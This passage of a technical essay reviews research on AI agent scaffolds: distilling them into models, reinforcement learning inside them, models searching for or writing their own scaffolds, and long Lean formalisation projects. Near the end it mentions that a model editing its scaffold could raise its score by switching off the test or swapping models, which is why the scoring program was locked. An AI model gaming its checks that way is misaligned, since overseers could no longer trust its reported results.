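Shortly before o1 appeared, Yu, Xu and colleagues tried to train a model to answer without writing any steps (*Distilling System 2 into System 1*, 2024). They used a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters as both teacher and student. One scaffold made the teacher rephrase a question before answering it. Another made it list criteria for judging an answer, apply each one separately and merge the scores. The researchers kept only the teacher's final answers, filtered most of them for consistency across repeated runs, and trained the student to give those answers directly.

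| Task | Without scaffold | In scaffold | After distillation | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 4.7 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 0.9 |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 1.2 |
| Judging answers (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 0 |

On the judging task, distillation cut the tokens used per judgement from about 2,100 with the scaffold to four with the student. On the letter task, much of the improvement came from the filtering. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not require the scaffold.

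Distillation failed completely on GSM8K, where the scaffold was an ordinary chain of thought. GSM8K problems take several steps that depend on one another, and the student had to start its answer immediately. Reasoning models avoid this difficulty because their training keeps the written steps.

### Learning to search from a teacher's traces

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) let the student write a longer output. They recorded the teacher's full trace, including its dead ends, and trained the student to write out a similar search by itself.

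The controlled experiments used small models trained from scratch on two tasks. One was to write strings of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing each bracket with its match in the right order, so that ([]) is valid and ([)] isn't. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target without getting it stuck, here on a grid of 25 squares. The model inside the teacher and the standard student each had about 680,000 parameters.

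One scaffold backtracked at random, with a probability that depended on how much the latest step had hurt. If V is the estimated chance that the model will finish correctly from a given point, the scaffold undid a step with probability

1 − V(after the step) / V(before the step)

subject to a small minimum. A step that cut the chance of success from 50% to 10% had an 80% probability of being undone. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A* search. It kept a queue of board positions, always continued from the most promising one, and considered only the two moves that the model rated most likely.

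Students of the same size never matched their teachers. Those trained from scratch on the traces did worse than the original model, and those that started as copies of it scored about the same. Gai and colleagues tried up to 20 times as many traces, longer training, different trace formats and different mixtures of traces with ordinary solutions, but none of these closed the gap. On Sokoban, the A* teacher solved about 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with longer solutions.

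Part of the gap in the backtracking experiments may come from the checker. In one version, the scaffold estimated V from a single attempted completion when it generated the training traces, but from 1,000 completions in evaluation. The student therefore learned from much noisier estimates than those used by the scaffold it had to match. It also had no checker at test time, so it had to predict when to backtrack. The A* results are easier to interpret because that scaffold ranked positions by a simple distance formula.

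### What narrowed the gap

Gai and colleagues varied the student's size while keeping the teacher fixed, and larger students did better. The largest students outperformed the backtracking teacher on Sokoban. With A*, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student closed it.

They also tried a simpler scaffold for brackets, which deleted the last four tokens whenever a checker found a mistake. They report that a student of the same size matched this teacher on familiar strings. However, the best student recovered only about half of the gain achieved by a teacher with a perfect checker on familiar strings, and about an eighth on strings with a different mix of brackets. The student had learned to write a "go back" token, but outside code still had to delete the mistake when that token appeared.

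A third experiment varied the length of the chain of thought. The model had to work out expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. For (7 + 8) × 3, it would replace 7 + 8 with 4, the remainder of 15, and then replace 4 × 3 with 1. Models trained to write only the first few steps did poorly without the scaffold. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 steps on, the model did as well without the scaffold as with it. The scaffold gave the model unusual help by sampling 16 candidates for each step and keeping one that agreed with the known solution.

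The competition mathematics experiment is closer to real use. The teacher ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in a tree of calls. In the largest tree, the model first attempted the problem in 64 separate calls. Each of the next 16 calls wrote a new solution from four of these attempts, four more calls did the same with those solutions, and a final call produced the answer. This 85-call tree scored 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single call. Students of the same size levelled off near 36%, which gives R of about 0.4. They recovered most of the gain from small trees, but collapsed when Gai and colleagues trained them on trees with three levels of merging.

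Adjusting more of the same model's parameters made little difference, while a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. The larger student may not have learned the tree's method, because larger models usually solve more problems to begin with. Gai and colleagues had also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the students didn't work through hard problems in their usual way. And a student writing a single transcript couldn't make independent attempts the way the tree's 64 calls did.

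Sometimes a trace is too long to learn from. Gai and colleagues tested similar trees on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters trained to write proofs. Trees with five to seven calls brought no clear gain. A tree with 40 calls brought a clear one, but its traces ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the context window available for training, so the team didn't train a student on them.

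### A path through a small graph

Gai and colleagues also proved that some students can't reproduce a scaffold's work however well they are trained. Their example is the task of finding whether a path joins two points in a graph, a set of points with one-way links between some of them.

Suppose the task is to find whether there is a path from S to T among six points, S, A, B, C, D and T, with the links S→A, S→B, A→C, C→A, B→D and D→T. The model only answers questions such as "Is there a link from B to D?" The scaffold keeps a visited set of every point reached so far and a frontier of the points reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible link from the frontier to an unvisited point.

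| Round | Frontier | Questions asked | Links found | Visited set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 5 | S→A, S→B | S, A, B |
| 2 | A, B | 6 | A→C, B→D | S, A, B, C, D |
| 3 | C, D | 2 | D→T | S, A, B, C, D, T |

The scaffold finds a path after 13 questions. The link from C back to A can't trap it in a loop, because A is already in the visited set. For N points, this method needs at most N² questions. The student's task is harder, because it receives the whole table of links and has to decide by itself whether a path exists.

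The proof compares three classes of problem. AC⁰ contains problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, no matter how large the input. The number of gates can grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its size. Looking up one link is in AC⁰. TC⁰ also allows gates that count, such as one that switches on when more than half of its inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can do anything that a transformer, the usual type of language model, does in one forward pass.

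NL is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. Finding a path is in NL because the computer only has to remember its current point and guess the next link. It is also among the hardest problems in NL, since a simple AC⁰ circuit can turn any other problem in the class into a question about a path.

If NL is not contained in TC⁰, as Gai and colleagues assume, then no student can answer every question about paths in one forward pass. Most experts believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. If such a student existed, path-finding would be in TC⁰. So would every other problem in NL, because turning it into a path question adds only a fixed number of layers. That would contradict the assumption.

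A short chain of thought doesn't take the student beyond TC⁰, if "short" means that the chain's length grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. For example, a graph with 1,000 points has a table of a million possible links, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. A chain of 20 symbols, each either 0 or 1, can take about a million forms. A circuit can check them all in parallel with only two extra layers, which keeps the student within TC⁰. A chain of a million symbols could take 2 to the power of a million forms, far too many to check this way.

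The bound therefore doesn't apply to long reasoning. A model that writes a long enough chain could work through the search in the table above, adding points to the visited set as it goes. But a search through 1,000 points can take up to a million questions, and writing them all out would create the same length problem as in the QED-Nano traces.

The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the graph, so it doesn't give the size at which a particular model fails, or rule out a student that handles every graph people actually give it. In this example the scaffold does all the searching while the model looks up entries in a table, but an agent with a command line could write a short search program and run it. The theorem is good evidence that some tasks need a long computation somewhere, but much weaker evidence that people have to build that computation into a scaffold.

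The experiments don't depend on the unproved assumption, but they are limited because Gai and colleagues trained students only to imitate finished traces. They explain their results by citing other work showing that imitation can fail when the student has too little capacity. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts might get more out of a model of the same size.

### Teaching habits instead of traces

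Other training methods correct the student's own attempts. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions without a scaffold while a fixed copy of itself guided it token by token. The copy also had material that a scaffold had prepared, such as an outline of the solution or similar cases with known answers. The student learned to match the copy's token probabilities.

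When predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the original model scored 55.3 out of 100 alone and 60.2 in the scaffold. The student scored 69.5 alone and 68.4 with the scaffold restored. On classifying chemical reactions, the student's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.6% when the scaffold returned. These results support Brown's view that extra structure can hinder a model that no longer needs it. But GRPO training without any scaffold reached 62.4 on the legal task and 90.0% on the chemical one, so most of the improvement on the chemical task came from training on the task itself.

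Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can absorb habits such as splitting up a problem and checking the result, but can't absorb live access to outside information.

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a missing tool can ruin distillation. The study used Qwen3.5-9B and three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark, and working out which chemicals react to form a given product. An automated search had built a specialised scaffold for each kind of task, with its own tools, instructions and checks. The aim was to train a student model that kept the scaffolds' benefits while running in a minimal loop with only a command line.

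On the chemistry task, they compared several sources of training examples. All the students took the same 100-question test in the minimal loop.

| Source of training examples | Success during collection | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal loop | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student in the specialised scaffold | 39.4% | 12% |
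| Student corrected by Sol, without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student corrected by Sol, with the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student corrected by Sol, with the scaffold's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved more problems in the specialised scaffold than in the minimal loop, but training the student on those scaffold runs made it much worse in the minimal loop. The student had learned to call the scaffold's tools, which the minimal loop didn't have, so its calls kept failing and it often ran out of turns.

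*Harness-Zero* avoids this problem by turning the specialised scaffold into a private manual for a reviewer. During data collection, the student works in the minimal loop and proposes one step at a time. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, either accepts the step or makes the smallest correction the manual calls for. For example, if the student tries to finish without checking its work, the reviewer can replace that step with code that runs a check. Every correction must be one the student could have written itself. The loop then runs the step and adds the result to the student's history. After data collection, Ye and colleagues train the student on the accepted steps and remove the reviewer.

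| Task | Original model, minimal loop | Original model, specialised scaffold | Student, minimal loop | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 1.6 |
| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 1.5 |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 0.7 |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% | 1.1 |

The student scored 21 points higher on average than the original model, which is a large gain. Its 2.6-point lead over the specialised scaffold could easily be chance, since each test had at most 100 items and Ye and colleagues ran it once. The student also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens, because it no longer had to read the scaffold's long instructions at every step.

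Ye and colleagues also checked the student for 28 habits that the original model showed only in the specialised scaffolds. On average, the student showed them in 82% of the cases where the scaffold had produced them. It inspected the spreadsheet before editing it in 32 of 32 cases, but retrieved every page of a long list in only 21 of 53.

This student matched its scaffold's results without being larger than the original model, while the students in Gai and colleagues' study fell short. One reason may be that it still had a loop and a command line, so it could run code and respond to the results. Its scaffolds for spreadsheets and apps also mostly taught routines, whereas those in that study carried out searches. The student recovered least on chemistry, where the scaffold supplied knowledge of reactions and code for checking molecules. The reviewer, Sol, was also much stronger than the student.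 Corrections without the manual didn't help on chemistry, so Sol's judgement wasn't enough by itself, but the method may work less well with a weaker reviewer.

One model trained on all three tasks averaged 35.8%, better than the original but worse than the three separate students, so replacing several scaffolds with one model may take more data. Ye and colleagues also found that some functions, such as managing the context window, aren't easy to turn into steps a student can copy.

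*EvoIn* (2026) takes a similar approach but edits the traces after the run. An agent rewrites passages that rely on the improved scaffold's instructions so that they read as the model's own reasoning. The student is then trained and tested in the original scaffold.

### Training inside the scaffold

Developers can also keep the scaffold and train the model to work better in it. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning and existing coding agents, without changing the agents' code. Each agent already sends its requests to a model over a network connection. *Polar* redirects those requests to the model being trained and records each token the model writes, along with the token's probability, which the training algorithm, GRPO, uses. Tests score the finished program, and training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote, not on text the scaffold inserted.

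*LEGO-RL* (2026) also works with unmodified scaffolds. Its record-keeping has to allow for scaffolds that shorten or rewrite the history between calls, because training shouldn't reward or penalize the model for text it didn't write.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four scaffolds and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold it was trained in. Training raised the score from 3.8% to 26.4% in Codex, from 29.8% to 34.6% in Claude Code and from 34.2% to 40.4% in Pi. In Qwen Code, which the model's developer built, the score rose only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Much of the Codex gain probably came from learning an unfamiliar set of tools. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in the other three scaffolds before training.

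Such gains may not carry over to another scaffold. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four scaffolds. They also compared two ways of grouping attempts for GRPO. If every attempt at a task succeeds in scaffold X and fails in scaffold Y, grouping attempts by scaffold gives each one a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. Pooling equal numbers of attempts from both gives the successes a weight of +1 and the failures −1. The model then learns from the task, but it may also pick up habits that only suit X.

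Using separate or pooled groups made little difference. Across the four training scaffolds, average scores rose by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled ones. In a minimal scaffold that the model hadn't trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, and chance could explain both. Scores varied much more between scaffolds, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. These results are discouraging for transfer, but the model solved so few tasks that it had little success to learn from. It also learned almost entirely from old runs instead of making new attempts as it improved.

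Developers have begun to vary the scaffold during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model of the same name, warns that training in one scaffold can tie a model's methods to that scaffold. It also finds large commercial scaffolds poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because they contain many instructions that don't affect whether the task succeeds, and a model rewarded only for success can learn to ignore them. The developers instead train the model in many small scaffolds assembled from interchangeable parts.

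*HarnessBandit* (2026) automatically chooses which scaffold to train a model in next, favouring those where the model is learning and where the learning seems likely to help elsewhere. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this beat two simpler mixtures of scaffolds on new tasks in a new scaffold. But the model solved no more of the tasks on all three attempts than it had before training.

### Task skill and interface skill

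A model that fails in a new scaffold may lack the knowledge and reasoning that the task requires, or it may be unable to carry out a solution with that scaffold's tools. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) call the first ability task skill and the second interface skill, and they tested the two separately in *Learning What vs. Learning How*. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs by a larger model and then swapped the scaffolds. A similar swap seemed necessary to explain the gaps on ARC-AGI-3.

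Training in one scaffold could destroy performance in another. In one benchmark, a model calls functions over several turns, and the scaffolds differ mainly in how the model must write the calls. Training with the model's built-in format raised the score in that format from 44.6% to 53.8% but lowered the score in JSON, another common format, from 33.5% to 0.1%. Training on all three formats together raised the score in each, to between 49% and 60%.

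Lee and colleagues invented an exercise called rehearsal to find out what the model had lost. The instructions give the model the solution, such as which functions to call and in what order, and the model only has to carry it out in the target scaffold. This teaches it the interface but very little about solving the task. They combined rehearsal with ordinary demonstrations of the task from other scaffolds.

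| Training | Calling functions | Using medical records | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 3.7% | 18.0% |
| Demonstrations in other scaffolds | 8.5% | 2.0% | 19.8% |
| Rehearsal in the target scaffold | 32.5% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 58.8% | 34.4% | 37.0% |
| Demonstrations in the target scaffold | 55.2% | 21.7% | 54.7% |

Each kind of training alone made the model worse at calling functions, but the two together beat the original model by 14 points. The demonstrations must have taught the model something useful that it couldn't yet express in the target scaffold. The puzzles are also good evidence for this, because rehearsal there only involved copying out an answer, which taught the model nothing about solving puzzles. But the combination still scored 18 points below direct demonstrations on the puzzles, so the two skills aren't always fully separable.

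Reinforcement learning did much less damage than imitation. Training the original model with GRPO in one medical scaffold raised its score there from 36.1% to 59.8%, and its scores in three other scaffolds stayed level or rose. The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation, because Lee and colleagues trained the imitating models to predict everything in the record, including the scaffold's own messages, while GRPO trained the model only on its own output. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning in one scaffold need not make a model dependent on it. But Li and colleagues cite work in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed.

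Rehearsal could also help explain why GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points in Ramp's generic scaffold. OpenAI could have Terra rehearse in that scaffold with the solutions supplied, then test it on new tasks. If Terra regained most of the lost points, it would have lacked skill with the interface rather than help with the work.

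## Can models write their own scaffolds?

Training moves a scaffold's work into the model. The scaffold could also stay outside the model as code, with models writing it instead of people. Cotton-Barratt suggested this in 2023 as a response to the bitter lesson, and in 2026 several teams built systems that work this way.

### Searching for a better scaffold

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the job to a coding agent. Their loop works roughly like this:

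```
store = starting scaffolds, with their scores and logs
repeat about 20 times:
    the coding agent reads what it wants from store
    the coding agent writes a few new scaffolds
    for each new scaffold that runs:
        test it on the search tasks
        add its code, scores and logs to store
test the best scaffolds one last time
```

The coding agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the model inside the scaffolds stayed fixed. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. The store soon outgrew the agent's context window, so the agent searched it with ordinary file commands.

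The agent wrote better scaffolds when it could read full logs of earlier runs. On a text classification task, the median new scaffold scored 50.0% with the logs, 34.6% with only the code and scores, and 34.9% with written summaries added to the code and scores. A log shows where a run went wrong, and the summaries apparently left out details the agent needed.

In one search, an agent tried to improve a scaffold that solved 64.4% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. In each of the first two rounds, it combined a bug fix with a new prompt, and the score fell to 58.9% and then 57.8%. It noticed that both versions shared the new prompt, so it restored the old one and tested fixes alone, which raised the score to 63.3%. Three more changes also failed. In round seven, it left the control loop unchanged and added a command that lists the available files, programming languages and memory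 before the first model call. This version was the best scaffold of the run. The added command saves the model two to four steps of exploration without directing its reasoning.

The table compares the scaffolds from these searches with the best hand-built alternatives that Lee, Nair and colleagues report.

| Task | Best hand-built scaffold | Scaffold found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
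| Text classification, nine datasets not used in the search | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad mathematics with a library of solved problems | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The text classification results are the most convincing, because the final tests used new examples and the scaffold also did well on unfamiliar datasets. But about 70% of the gain on the original three datasets came from one, in which the model predicts criminal charges. The Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. The hand-built scaffold that scored 81.8% is ForgeCode, and the team couldn't reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code.

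### Which parts of the new scaffold help?

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues started with a coding agent whose only tool was a command line. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, diagnosed the failures and edited the scaffold, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model. For each edit, it had to predict which tasks the change would fix and which it might break. The system checked those predictions in the next round and undid edits that hadn't worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex.

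Lin and colleagues then added one new part at a time to the starting scaffold. "Control code" here means code that runs around the model's actions, such as a check that runs when the model tries to finish.

| Version | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New control code only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
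| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All new parts | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The control code and the system prompt each changed the score by about two tasks, so either effect could easily be luck. The evidence is strongest for memory, which had an effect of about five tasks. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, memory alone beat the complete scaffold by 10 points. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts pushed the model to recheck its work, which used up its limited time and steps.

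The memory is also text, so the results don't simply show that code works better than text. The memory contains 12 lessons about particular situations, whereas the system prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules. GPT-5.4 may have followed most of those rules already, while the lessons gave it information it would otherwise have had to discover. The list of files and languages that worked for Meta-Harness also gave the model information.

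The complete scaffold also raised scores for other models, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Lin and colleagues conclude that tools, memory and control code carry over between models, while written strategy doesn't. That may be right, but they didn't test the parts separately on other models. The other models also faced the same 89 tasks, so lessons specific to those tasks would have helped them. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the new scaffold scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. The new scaffold used 12% fewer tokens.

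The model also predicted only 11% of the tasks that each round broke, compared with 51% of the tasks that each round fixed. This is a serious weakness in an automatic designer, because a scaffold that makes a strong model fail tasks it would otherwise complete can do more harm than good.

### Strong models building for weaker ones

A strong model can also write a scaffold for a cheaper one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each builder model 195 labelled questions and access to a target model, then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The questions were about what people believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away.

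GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of the 72 runs. It scored 48.8% with a plain prompt, and every scaffold raised its score, to 76.3% on average. The best run reached 91.2%, compared with 93.9% for a scaffold that people had designed for such questions. More testing didn't lead to better scaffolds, but when Claude Opus 4.7 was the builder, increasing its reasoning effort from low to extra high raised the target's average score from 71.1% to 85.6%.

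The better scaffolds mostly took work away from the target model. In the best run, ordinary code and rules answered 86% of the questions. In another, they answered all of them and scored 87.9%. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment, in which a scaffold contains a complete program and the model hardly matters. These results therefore show that strong models can turn well-structured questions into programs, but much less about how far a scaffold can improve a weak model's own reasoning.

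The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points on average, but raised that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that started at 76.1%, by only 11. Much of that difference arose because Gemini had less room to improve. The scaffolds gained 51% of the available points for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. But nearly all of Gemini's gain came from one of the four benchmarks. On questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, Gemini's score fell from 82% to 77%. Each of the five builders made Gemini worse on at least one benchmark.

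### A new scaffold for each task

Millidge had objected that experts don't solve every problem with the same cycle. An agent could meet this objection by designing its scaffold while it works. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes such an agent, called DOLORES. It writes a short Python program that divides its task into parts. The program handles some parts with ordinary code and others by asking the model a single question. If a part is too complicated for either, the program passes it to a fresh copy of DOLORES, which writes its own program.

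Suppose the task is to find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" has had the most matches with a tie-break. The program prompts the model to identify the city, then calls a copy of DOLORES to list San Francisco's courts. It can call another copy to work out how a tie-break appears in a list of scores. Code then counts the tie-breaks and picks the court with the highest total. DOLORES receives each result before it writes the next piece of code, so it can change the plan partway through.

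DOLORES beat ReAct and three other scaffolds in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, it scored 24.8% higher than the best rival in relative terms, but it used 12.9 times as many tokens. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, the researchers gave the strongest rival a similar number of tokens and took a majority vote among its answers. This changed the rival's scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES stayed ahead.

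DOLORES can fit its scaffold to each task, but in these tests it had to learn how from examples written by people. Each benchmark had 5 to 10 of them, showing how to divide up similar tasks. In a test with Qwen3-32B, removing the examples lowered scores by about 70% on average, which put DOLORES below plain ReAct on all three benchmarks that ReAct could attempt. Replacing the examples with general advice on dividing up tasks gave even lower scores. The models were Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and stronger ones may need fewer examples or none.

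### Do the gains hold on new tasks?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring scaffold tends to overestimate it, because the top score is partly luck. On average, luck inflates the winner's score by half the gap it creates between the best and worst of several equally good scaffolds. In the earlier formula for that gap, d is about 3.1 for 10 scaffolds and 4.6 for 60. If 13% of outcomes again change between reruns, the best of 60 equally good scaffolds would score about 6 points too high after one run each on 89 tasks. With ten scaffolds and two runs each, as in Lin and colleagues' search, the inflation would be about 3 points. Their gain of 7.3 points is larger, but some of it may come from fitting the scaffold to those particular tasks.

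Testing on new tasks removes both problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. The original scaffold and the new ones both averaged 63.2%. A test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but this result doesn't support the larger gains from searches that reused their tasks for testing.

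*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at the company Scale AI. In 180 runs, five models tried to improve deliberately simple scaffolds for four benchmarks, with the final test tasks hidden. The paper reports gains as a share of the available points. The table converts these to ordinary scores, averaged over three runs, for the best pairing of builder model and coding agent on each benchmark.

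| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best model-written scaffolds | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 45% | 51% |

The models made very large improvements, but the best of them beat existing scaffolds on only two of the four benchmarks. They also gained less when the starting scaffold was better. On Terminal-Bench, they captured 31% of the available points when the starting scaffold solved no tasks, 13% when it solved 24%, and 2% when it solved 38%. GAIA showed the same pattern. Models in mid-2026 were good at repairing weak scaffolds but improved competent ones much less, which fits the small differences between coding scaffolds in general.

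That may change as models improve. Ursekar and colleagues tested older Claude Opus and GPT models on two of the benchmarks, and on both, the scaffolds the models wrote improved steadily with successive releases over eight months. On every benchmark except GAIA, though, each scaffold kept only part of its gain when they ran it with a different model.

A search also favours whatever the score rewards. In one OfficeQA run, the last three versions of the scaffold Claude Opus 5 wrote only raised the number of parallel attempts at each question, from four to five to six. The extra attempts may be worth the cost, but the score didn't include it. Like reinforcement learning, search gets little useful feedback on work that no program can score reliably.

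Some teams try to prevent overfitting by restricting the search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, reject any edit that mentions a particular task or test. They also ask the agent where the scaffold hindered it, and use a complaint only if the record of the run supports it. Their method raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the improvement carried over to new tasks. However, Lin and colleagues' equally basic starting scaffold scored 75.2% with GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. The tasks or settings must have differed, and part of the 12-point gain may come from fixing an unusually weak starting scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work on very different kinds of task.

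Searching for a scaffold takes a lot of compute because every candidate scaffold has to attempt many tasks. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of search required at least 1,780 agent runs. That much compute is easy to justify for a scaffold that thousands of people will use, but not for an occasional job. A new model may also need a new search, since the best scaffold depends partly on the model.

### Does a self-written scaffold count?

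A scaffold that a model writes for itself is still a scaffold, because it remains outside the model and removing it can lower the score. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini scored 17 to 22 points higher with scaffolds it had written for itself than with a plain prompt. The scaffolds' code preserved what the model had learned from 195 labelled questions.

Models have absorbed some of the skill of designing scaffolds. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. On text classification, it performed about as well as Meta-Harness, which used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 to write the scaffolds. Commercial and open-source agents are moving in the same direction. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, one of the coding agents they studied, writes and improves its own "skills", which are saved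 instructions for particular kinds of work.

The boundary is less clear when a model writes code during a task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built a library of programs for a maze game. The saved code is mainly a convenience if the model could soon replace it with something as good in a minimal loop. Meta-Harness's list of files and languages is close to this, because the model can find the same information in a few steps. But if replacing the code would take another 32-hour search, it contains knowledge that the model doesn't have.

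People still decide what counts as an improvement. Lin and colleagues let GPT-5.4 edit almost every part of its scaffold but locked the scoring program and the model settings. Otherwise, the model could have raised its score by switching off the test or substituting a different model.

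## Which jobs stay outside the model?

A scaffold that a model writes for itself still runs outside the model, but better models might make that code unnecessary. If a model reasoned without error, engineers could delete the code that directs its deliberation, much of which reasoning models have already replaced. It is less clear whether they could delete the code that runs actions, stores records, enforces permissions, checks results and manages parallel work. Two mathematical projects from 2026, each lasting more than a week, provide evidence on most of these jobs at a larger scale than short benchmarks do.

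### Two long mathematical runs

Both projects rewrote published human proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Human proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof can't have gaps, so the rewriting is a huge job even when the mathematics is known.

In August 2026, Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's project timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also commented occasionally on priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

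In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, describes the software that solved this problem and adds that the agents had duplicated one another's work. The software breaks a theorem into small statements and keeps a graph of which statements depend on which others, and the agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, so agents could search for results to reuse.

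This is good evidence that the agents needed an external record, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic didn't rerun the successful setup with only the graph removed, and about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. The researcher who led the project also helped design Prove2Me.

The other project was larger and involved more people. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that in October, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page, *The Classification of Finite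 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people: the principal investigator, 22 people who contributed only engineering, four who contributed only mathematics, and four who contributed both.

*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, is the most detailed account of how Axiom organised the work. Axiom started with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed through GitHub's task tracker. On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the project completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were so large that nobody could tell how much of each was done. Axiom split them into smaller ones and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the needed result.

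People also helped with the mathematics. The agents found a counterexample to a step in an argument published in 1986, so the proof needed another approach. Axiom consulted two experts in group theory, and the key idea came from a theory that one of them had proposed in 1976. The agents then constructed and proved a new theorem to complete the approach.

### Acting and remembering

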